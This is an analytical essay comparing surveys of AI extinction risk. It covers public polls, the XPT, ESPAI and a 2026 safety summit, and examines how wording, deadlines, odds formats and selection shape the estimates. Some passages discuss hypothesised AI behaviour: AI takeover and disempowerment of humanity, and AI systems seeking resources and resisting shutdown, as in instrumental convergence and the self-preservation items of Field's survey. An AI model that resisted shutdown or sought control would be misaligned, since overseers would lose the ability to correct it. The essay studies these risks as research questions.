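| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
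| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI destroys humanity at some point | 53% likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI someday destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

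Some polls that seem to be about extinction are about milder outcomes. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Such harm could be far less than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from fraud to mass death.

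### After the warnings of September 2026

SmarterArticles concludes from the POLITICO poll that the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger led more people to expect AI to destroy humanity. But the difference between 53% in the Yahoo poll and 63% in the POLITICO poll is not evidence of this, because the 53% called that outcome likely, while the 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. To show a change, pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after the warnings.

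When Quinnipiac repeated one of its questions in late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer, however, because the question is about daily life.

In YouGov's polls, the share of respondents concerned that AI could end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported in 2025 that the share had risen again since March of that year, so concern was growing well before Coxon resigned. It probably grew further afterwards, since YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

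Concern about extinction has grown since 2023 almost entirely among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That month, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax. In the poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious.

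Liberals and conservatives face the same technology, so a gap that opened between them within three years probably has a lot to do with which leaders and news sources they trust. That makes the polls weaker evidence about the risk itself. In 2023, Rethink Priorities even found that a slightly larger share of Republicans than Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction (6% versus 3%).

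### Surveys that ask for a number

Few surveys of the public have asked for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public the XPT's questions, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 2%. This is close to the XPT AI experts' median and about five times the superforecasters'. However, the figure depends heavily on the question's format, as answers were far lower when the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance instead of a percentage.

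Rethink Priorities got a higher figure in June 2023, reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. It estimated that the median American adult would put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. The mean was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people thought there was no chance. As in ESPAI, a minority with very high answers pulled the mean far above the median.

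The medians of 2% and 15% are too far apart to establish what a typical American believes. But the machine learning researchers' 5% falls between them, and both medians are far below 53%. Much of the apparent gap between a worried public and less worried researchers therefore comes from comparing a share of people with a probability.

### The public and AI experts on the same questions

The public is more negative than AI experts about most effects of AI. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts through AI conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15%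 of the experts.

The public was more concerned than experts about some effects of AI, but not all. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of experts. The two groups were equally concerned about biased decisions by AI (55% each), and experts were slightly more concerned than the public about AI giving people inaccurate information.

Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* describes a smaller comparison with similar results. In July 2025, 1,005 adults answered questions that several hundred experts had answered earlier. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about what AI would do to people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and was more likely to answer "don't know".

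Neither study asked about extinction, and their results don't easily carry over to it. An expert can expect AI to help the country and still see a real chance of disaster, as many ESPAI respondents did. The public's answers about extinction may partly express a general dislike of AI. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry about AI was more closely related to whether they expected net harm from it than to whether they expected extinction.

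Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people less afraid of extinction. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. These people rated their own knowledge and may have overestimated it. In another YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all adults.

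Nearly all of these figures are American, and Americans are unusually wary of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, one of the highest shares among those countries. The median was 34%, and South Korea's share was 16%. Answers about extinction might differ between countries in the same way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026, suggests that Britain has moved in the same direction as the United States.

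### How firmly people hold these views

People who think AI will probably wipe out humanity might be expected to treat it as the most important issue in politics. Most do not. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25% both thought so and left AI out of their two top issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also listed AI:

2 / 27 ≈ 7%

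Among all voters, 6% listed AI, so those who expected it to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to consider it a leading issue.

Extinction from AI also ranks low among people's fears. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 72% said they worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all in daily life. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than picked an asteroid impact, while 42% picked nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people select up to three causes, and 55% included nuclear war.

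SmarterArticles adds two pieces of evidence for public indifference. A London march in February 2026, which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, drew only about 300 people, and AI does not appear in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries. The Gallup evidence is weak because the survey asked about a fixed list of 16 subjects that did not include AI, so respondents could not rank it.

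People who give AI extinction low priority may still sincerely believe it will happen. Someone who expects it only in the distant future, or who thinks voting will not stop it, could reasonably care more about this year's prices. AI researchers show a milder version of the same pattern, since few of them name extinction as their main worry.

Answers also change easily with the options offered, which is stronger evidence that many of them are shallow. In September 2026, CBS News and Quinnipiac asked Americans, about a week apart, what AI companies should do about the speed of development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives both wordings. CBS News offered a plain choice between stopping, slowing down, keeping the current pace and speeding up, and 12% chose to stop. A temporary halt with a stated purpose is easier to support than an indefinite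 one, and 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing down included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated".

The way a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine frightening machines, though its own poll also offered more answer options than Monmouth's.

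The Yahoo poll had a similar weakness. It gave no "not sure" option for the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, so people without an opinion had to choose a side or skip it. Another question, on whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, did include that option, and 13% chose it. On this question, 47% expected a mostly negative effect, fewer than the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely. At least 6% of respondents therefore said AI would probably destroy humanity but did not say its effect would be mostly negative.

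Rethink Priorities warned that questions on this subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", which people form only when a pollster asks. To check whether embarrassment led respondents to hide their real views, it also asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they held that view. This doesn't suggest that many respondents were hiding their fear, although people may be bad at guessing what others think.

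Support for caution varies much less between polls than views on extinction do. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop, even though the questions were worded differently. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. People can hold these views without believing extinction is likely, since job losses, misuse and distrust of AI companies are sufficient reasons for caution.

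## Are the groups answering the same question?

The headline figures are answers to three different questions. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction from AI by 2100. The machine learning researchers' 5% is for extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline. The 25% from the safety researchers at the 2026 summit is for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not just AI, before 2100. The machine learning researchers' figure is 13 times the superforecasters', and the safety researchers' figure is 66 times the superforecasters'.

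Each difference between the questions multiplies or divides an answer by an amount that can be estimated, at least roughly. A few of these effects are easy to calculate, but others depend on evidence from a single person or experiment.

### Deadlines

Converting an estimate from one deadline to another is easy if the risk is the same every year. Half of the 655 researchers who had a 100-year deadline in the 2023 ESPAI gave 5% or less. A 5% risk means a 95% chance of surviving the century, so the risk over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is

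1 − 0.95^(77/100) ≈ 3.9%

This figure is still ten times the superforecasters' estimate, and ESPAI's medians are the same with and without the deadline, so the deadline explains little of the gap.

The conversion is much less safe when one period is short and the other long. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is an example. There are about 74 years from 2026 to 2100, or 7.4 decades, so at a constant 10% per decade the risk by 2100 would be

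1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

Nothing in Hubinger's post implies this. Someone can expect the danger to peak while AI is overtaking humans and to fall sharply if humanity gets through that period. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first decade and only 0.05% a year for the 64 years after it. The total by 2100 is then about 13%:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9995^64 ≈ 0.13

The same ten-year estimate is compatible with both 13% and 54%, and only the person who made it can say which is closer to their view.

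The XPT provides a check on the method because its participants forecast the same event for three dates. At a constant yearly risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, but their actual median for 2030 was nearly 400 times lower. The AI experts' 3% by 2100 would imply about 0.3% by 2030, but their median was about a sixteenth of that. Both groups expected the danger to come later, while people like Hubinger expect much of it soon, so a constant yearly risk fits neither view.

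### Extinction or disempowerment

The choice of event probably matters much more than the deadline. In discussing the 2026 summit survey, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly accepted Ryan Greenblatt's 25% chance that literal extinction would follow. Together these give

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

The same person could therefore answer 35% to a question about losing control and 9% to a question about extinction.

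The 9% is the chance that AI takes over within a decade and that humans then die out within 300 years of the takeover, the period Greenblatt's 25% covers. The chance of extinction within the decade must be lower. The chance by 2100 could be lower or higher, because some of those extinctions would come after 2100, while takeovers after the first decade would add new ones. Greenblatt also leaves out cases in which people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. A takeover could be horrific even without extinction, since Greenblatt expects one to kill about half of the people alive, on average across the possible outcomes.

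If extinction also makes up a quarter of other people's estimates, the summit's 25% includes about 6% for extinction and the machine learning researchers' 5% includes about 1.25%. This would explain more of the gap than any other difference in the questions. But the quarter is one person's guess, endorsed by another, and there is no good evidence that machine learning researchers would agree.

Leaving disempowerment out of a question may also lower people's estimates of extinction itself. AI Impacts notes that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A respondent asked only about "extinction" may picture a war or an engineered disease, and never think about AI systems gradually taking over the economy and the government. That person would then give a lower estimate for extinction than if they had first considered disempowerment and then asked how often it ends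 in everyone's death.

People also disagree about what disempowerment is. One summit respondent took it to mean a future in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. That respondent would not count a deliberate handover to successors who shared many of those values. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. These two could expect the same future and still give different probabilities. A third thought that ceding control would probably lead to extinction as well, in which case Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter would be far too low.

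### Causes and conditions

The summit's question did not name AI, so its answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. This would matter a lot for superforecasters, whose median for extinction from any cause was 1%, more than double their figure for AI. It probably matters much less for people who see AI as the main threat. If the summit's respondents rated the other dangers as the superforecasters did, excluding those dangers would lower their 25% estimate by less than one percentage point.

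Causes of extinction can also be hard to separate. If an AI system's false warning of an attack started a nuclear war that killed everyone, the extinction could be attributed to AI or to nuclear weapons. The summit respondent who thought mainly of nuclear war might have given a very different answer to a question about AI alone.

A simple correction for the cause named in each question could shift estimates in the wrong direction, because ESPAI respondents gave higher estimates on the loss-of-control version than on the broader plain version.

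Some estimates also depend on an assumption, most often that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The relation between an estimate with the assumption and one without it is

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

Someone who thinks AI could hardly cause extinction without AGI can ignore the last term. If they put the risk at 6% assuming AGI and the chance of AGI at 50%, their overall estimate should be about 3%. The more someone doubts that AGI is coming, the more the assumption raises their estimate.

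The XPT participants' answers fit this pattern. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 more than fourfold, but the AI experts' only threefold. The superforecasters had expected advanced AI later, with a median date of 2060 compared with 2046 for the AI experts, Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Under the shared assumption, the AI experts' estimate was 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain some, but not most, of the disagreement.

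None of the three headline questions includes such an assumption, so assumptions of this kind cannot explain the gap between their results. They matter more for quotations from individuals, who may be thinking of a world without new safeguards. An assumption of that kind more than doubled the median estimate in the 2020 survey of safety researchers.

### Averages and years

All three headline figures are medians. Comparing the machine learning researchers' mean of 16.2% with the superforecasters' median would make the gap look like a factor of 43 instead of 13. The choice between mean and median matters less for the summit survey, whose mean of 34% is about 1.4 times its median.

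The surveys also took place in different years. The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the summit's respondents answered in February 2026. Timing cannot explain the gap between superforecasters and machine learning researchers, because ESPAI also ran in 2022 and its median was already 5%. The median did not rise the following year, although researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2060 to 2047.

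The survey year could matter more for the summit if safety researchers have become more worried since 2022. Superforecasters may also have changed their minds, but they haven't answered the XPT's extinction question again, so nobody knows how much of the gap is due to the years between the two surveys.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of changing the questions comes from an experiment on members of the public. After the XPT, the tournament's organisers put its questions about existential risk to 912 college graduates recruited online. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

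The organisers then asked the same group again in a different format. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
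|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Respondents who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 50 now considered it a hundred times less likely than death by lightning. They also gave much lower estimates for catastrophes short of extinction.

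The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which was responsible. People who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results disagreed about the cause. One thought that percentages push people towards numbers between 1 and 99. Another suspected that a list full of very rare events leads people to give very small answers, and proposed repeating the experiment with the same examples written as percentages. A third version would use odds with more common events, such as a fair die landing on five or an American dying in a car accident.

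Follow-up work by the organisers suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. When they removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger told Rodriguez that these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither their percentages nor their odds are literal estimates.

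Percentages can mislead. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, took an optimistic view of the risk of extinction from AI but put it at around 15%. That is about 1 in 7, which an optimist thinking in odds would be unlikely to choose.

But the public's odds in the experiment are also hard to believe. Superforecasters and specialists both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate was 600 times lower, at 1 in 15 million, even though it covered extinction from all causes combined. Answering in odds did not make these respondents' estimates more accurate.

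Examples can improve a guess in other cases. In their conversation, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger thought the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess about one event, and it can be checked against death records, which don't exist for extinction.

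### Would researchers' answers fall too?

If a change of format had the same effect on machine learning researchers, their 5% estimate would fall below one in ten million. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to the researchers "at some scale", though the researchers' technical training might reduce it. AI Impacts gives several reasons why the effect need not undermine the 5% estimate.

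People who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt they had to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and they seem to have no reason to write 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that researchers merely round up. It doesn't rule out a deeper confusion about small probabilities, because the public's median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts also points to the many higher answers. If 5% secretly meant less than 1%, it would be unclear what the people who wrote 10% or 50% had meant. This argument is stronger. In every version of the direct question, at least 41% of researchers answered 10% or more. Suppose those answers are sincere and every lower answer stands for practically zero. The mean would still be at least

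0.41 × 10% ≈ 4%

The median would fall sharply, but the survey would still show a large minority who see a serious risk. The high answers could also reflect confusion, since some members of the public gave high percentages too.

If careful thought led to tiny estimates, people who have thought about the subject for longer should give much lower answers than their colleagues, since they have presumably come across other rare events and had time to correct a careless number. In ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher answers. But they may have started thinking about AI because they were already worried, which would weaken this argument.

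An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, also expected a smaller effect in the XPT than among the public. Many of the experts had already formed considered views, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, so they evidently could use very small numbers without a list of examples.

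The original critic replied that a much smaller effect could still transform the results. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038% and the experts' 3% would become 0.0003%, so the gap would almost disappear. There is no evidence that this would happen, but the example shows why identical wording doesn't fully protect the comparison, since a format can affect one group more than another.

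There is some evidence that question format also affects researchers' answers. ESPAI asked some respondents how likely human-level machines were to exist by certain years, and asked others for the year by which the probability would reach certain levels. Grace and colleagues found that the wait for a 50% chance was 34 years when the years were fixed and 17 years when the probabilities were fixed. This twofold difference is large for a survey but tiny compared with a factor of 600,000.

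Nobody had repeated the "1 in X" experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts still knew of only one study that had found the effect. Until someone runs the experiment on researchers, there is no sound basis for adjusting their 5% estimate up or down because it was given as a percentage.

### How much of the gap is left?

The table applies these estimates to the two groups' medians, for comparison with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

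| Difference | Machine learning researchers, 5% | Safety researchers at the summit, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Divide by about 1.3 | No change |
| Event | Divide by 4, if Greenblatt's share is typical | Divide by 4, if Greenblatt's share is typical |
| Cause | No change | Subtract less than 1 point |
| Condition | No change | No change |
| Statistic | No change, since all are medians | No change, since all are medians |
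| Year | Little or no change | Unknown |
| Format | Unknown | Unknown |

Adjusting for differences in the event and the deadline reduces the machine learning researchers' estimate from 5% to about 1%, which is two and a half times the superforecasters' estimate. This assumes that a quarter of the 5% is for literal extinction. If half of it is, the adjusted estimate is about 1.9%, or five times the superforecasters'. If nearly all of it is, the adjusted estimate is ten times theirs.

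Dividing the summit's estimate by four as well gives about 6%, 16 times the superforecasters' estimate. Even if only a tenth of the original 25% were for extinction, the result would be more than six times the superforecasters' estimate. Differences in the questions could explain most of the gap between superforecasters and machine learning researchers, but a substantial gap between superforecasters and safety researchers would remain unless the format or the four years between the surveys had a very large effect.

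These adjustments assume that the same share applies to every respondent. But people who give 50% for losing control may also think extinction is more likely to follow than people who give 2% do. The median answer to a separate question about extinction could then differ from a quarter of the original median.

### Groups that answered identical questions

The clearest comparison is within the XPT, where differences in the deadline or in whether the question included disempowerment cannot explain the eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

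The public survey's median estimates for extinction from AI were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The 2050 figure is more than 30 times the superforecasters' 0.03% and almost the same as the AI experts' 1.1%. The public's 2100 estimate was also closer to the experts'. But the public answered an online survey, while the other two groups had months of discussion before giving their final estimates.

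This means that people can reach an estimate of a few percent without specialist knowledge. But the public's agreement with the experts is only weak support for the experts' number, because the public gave a different number when the question format changed. Nobody has checked whether the experts would do the same.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared machine learning researchers directly with American voters. In October 2023, the same month as ESPAI, it surveyed 118 researchers with recent papers at three leading conferences and 396 voters from an online panel. Both groups rated 18 possible harms from AI, in random order, including the likelihood that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction".

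Voters rated existential risks as more likely than the researchers did, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The category covered extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a dystopia under AI rule. Both groups considered these disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened.

Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, a tenth of ESPAI's response rate, and the subject line of their invitation mentioned AI risks. That might have attracted worried researchers, in which case the true difference from voters would be larger. It might also have attracted researchers who wanted to dismiss the risks. The advertisement for voters mentioned only "societal issues", so the two groups were recruited differently even though they answered the same questions.

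Respondents also had to answer with a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have had to choose between 0%, which would mean extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is more than two and a half times that estimate. Such a slider can show that voters are more worried than researchers but cannot measure disagreements among people who think the risk is below 1%.

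Even on identical questions, AI experts and the public both worry more than superforecasters. Whether the public worries more than AI researchers varies by question. Voters were more worried than researchers in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, while the public's median was slightly below the AI experts' on the XPT question. These results need not conflict, because the XPT AI experts are a small, unusual group and the deadlines differed. There is no identically worded comparison for the largest headline gap, which is between superforecasters and AI safety researchers.

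### Designing a comparable survey

A survey that avoided these problems would put the same questions to all the groups within a few weeks, so that news about AI affected everyone's answers equally. It would also have these features:

- Separate questions about extinction and disempowerment. The extinction question would state how many survivors it allows, and the disempowerment question would say whether a voluntary handover to AI counts.
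- Several deadlines, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a question with no deadline. The answers would show when people expect the danger, so nobody would have to assume a constant yearly risk.
- Separate questions for the chance of AGI by a given date, the risk if it arrives and the risk if it doesn't.
- A clear rule for disasters with several causes, such as a nuclear war that AI helps to start.
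- Publication of every answer, with names removed, so that readers could compare medians, means and the spread of views.

Researchers would also need to test the answer format within each group. They could randomly assign a quarter of its members to each of four versions of the question, asking for percentages or odds, with or without a list of examples. If people gave lower answers whenever they saw the list, the list would be responsible. If they did so whenever they used odds, the form of the answer would be responsible. Giving some respondents different examples would show whether people were learning from the list or just copying its smallest number.

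Such a test would show which format gives lower answers, but not which gives more accurate ones. To measure accuracy, researchers would also have to ask respondents about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from insect stings. Karger told Rodriguez about a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. A format that is accurate for insect stings might not be accurate for AI, but one that is inaccurate for known risks would be a poor choice for asking about extinction.

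Much of this would be easy to add to existing surveys. ESPAI already assigns different versions of its questions at random, and around 650 researchers saw each of the two less common versions in 2023. Another version with the XPT's definition of extinction and 2100 deadline would show how many researchers give an answer near 0.38%, and how much of their 5% comes from futures in which people survive.

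## How much depends on who joins each group?

Even on identical questions, the XPT AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. Part of the reason may be who belongs to each group, since people weren't assigned to them at random. Safety researchers chose their field, and superforecasters earned their title in forecasting tournaments, so the groups may have differed in outlook before any of their members studied AI risk.

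### Worried before joining, or afterwards?

Safety researchers' high estimates could be a selection effect. People who already think AI might end humanity have more reason to make a career of preventing it than people who think the danger is tiny. Alternatively, studying the arguments may make people worried, whatever they thought at first.

If selection explains safety researchers' high estimates, future researchers should already give high estimates before they enter the field, and a random group of people who studied the same material should barely change their answers. If study explains them, both groups should start with ordinary estimates that rise as they read.

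A survey at one moment can't test these predictions, because both explanations can lead to the same answers. Imagine 1,000 researchers with one of two histories:

- **Selection.** At first, 100 of them put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. Then 50 of the worried people and 10 of the others go into AI safety, and nobody changes their mind.
- **Study.** At first, 50 put the risk at 30% and 950 put it at 2%. Then 60 of the unworried people go into AI safety for unrelated reasons, and the arguments persuade 50 of them that the risk is 30%.

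In both cases, the safety field ends up with 50 people who put the risk at 30% and 10 who put it at 2%. Among the other 940 researchers, 50 put it at 30% and 890 at 2%. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to question the same people before and after they joined the field, or choose at random who studies the arguments.

Knowing how much depends on who joins each group would not settle whether the high estimates are right. People who take up safety research because they are worried may have good reason to worry. Study could also raise people's estimates, either because the arguments are sound or because the reading is one-sided. People who find the case for AI risk weak usually move on to another subject instead of spending years refuting it, so newcomers may come across good arguments for worry more often than good arguments against it.

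### Superforecasters and the habit of expecting little change

Superforecasters earned their title on short-run questions. Most things change little over a year or two, so people who habitually expect little change will often score well. Tournaments may therefore select for this habit as well as for good judgement, and the habit would also lead to low estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters may instead acquire the habit by learning, over years of being scored, that dramatic predictions usually fail. A single survey could not distinguish these two explanations, because the estimates would be low in either case.

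There is some evidence that tournaments reward the habit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, individual XPT participants did no better than a rule of predicting no change on the questions that had resolved. The rule poorly predicted AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which superforecasters underestimated most. This error fits the idea that superforecasters lean too far towards the status quo, but it doesn't prove that their extinction estimates are wrong.

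Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent forecasting record, has given higher estimates than the typical superforecaster. But forecasters who are interested in AI risk may be more likely to join such a team, so its estimates could also reflect a selection effect.

### Familiarity and concern

If studying AI safety makes people more worried, researchers who know the safety literature should be more worried than their colleagues. Severin Field tested this for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing about 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Two thirds of the respondents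 were academics, and about 9%, or ten people at most, worked on AI safety.

Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it. More respondents, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

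Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

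These clusters of opinions don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

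Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but people who are already worried may also read more about safety. The handful of safety researchers in the sample could alone account for much of the correlation, because they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27.

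People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the respondents, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most barely knew the name of the argument that predicts them. In ESPAI, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. This is evidence against the view that low estimates come mainly from ignorance of the arguments.

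It is unclear whether worried researchers know less about machine learning. The most concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with its standard techniques. But in interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022, those who rejected the arguments for AI risk had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

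Field's survey included a small experiment that randomly assigned what each person read, so it could, in principle, separate the effect of learning about AI risk from the effect of who chooses to learn about it. One text was an explanation of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Others were an older warning about technology by Bill Joy and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline.

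Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text had a clearly larger effect than the others. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A short article is therefore unlikely to persuade most experts, but this result doesn't establish what effect years of study would have.

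An hour-long event had a clearer effect on a different audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

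Attendees answered an adapted version of the plain ESPAI question. They had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range beforehand and the 60–80% range afterwards. The median could only move a whole range at a time, so the apparent rise of 20 percentage points may overstate the change. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

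| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' shift is limited evidence that hearing the arguments can make people more worried. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People answered just after listening to a speaker who hoped to persuade them, and some may have felt pressure to agree, although the poll was anonymous. They also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments could have led them to rate it lower than they would have beforehand.

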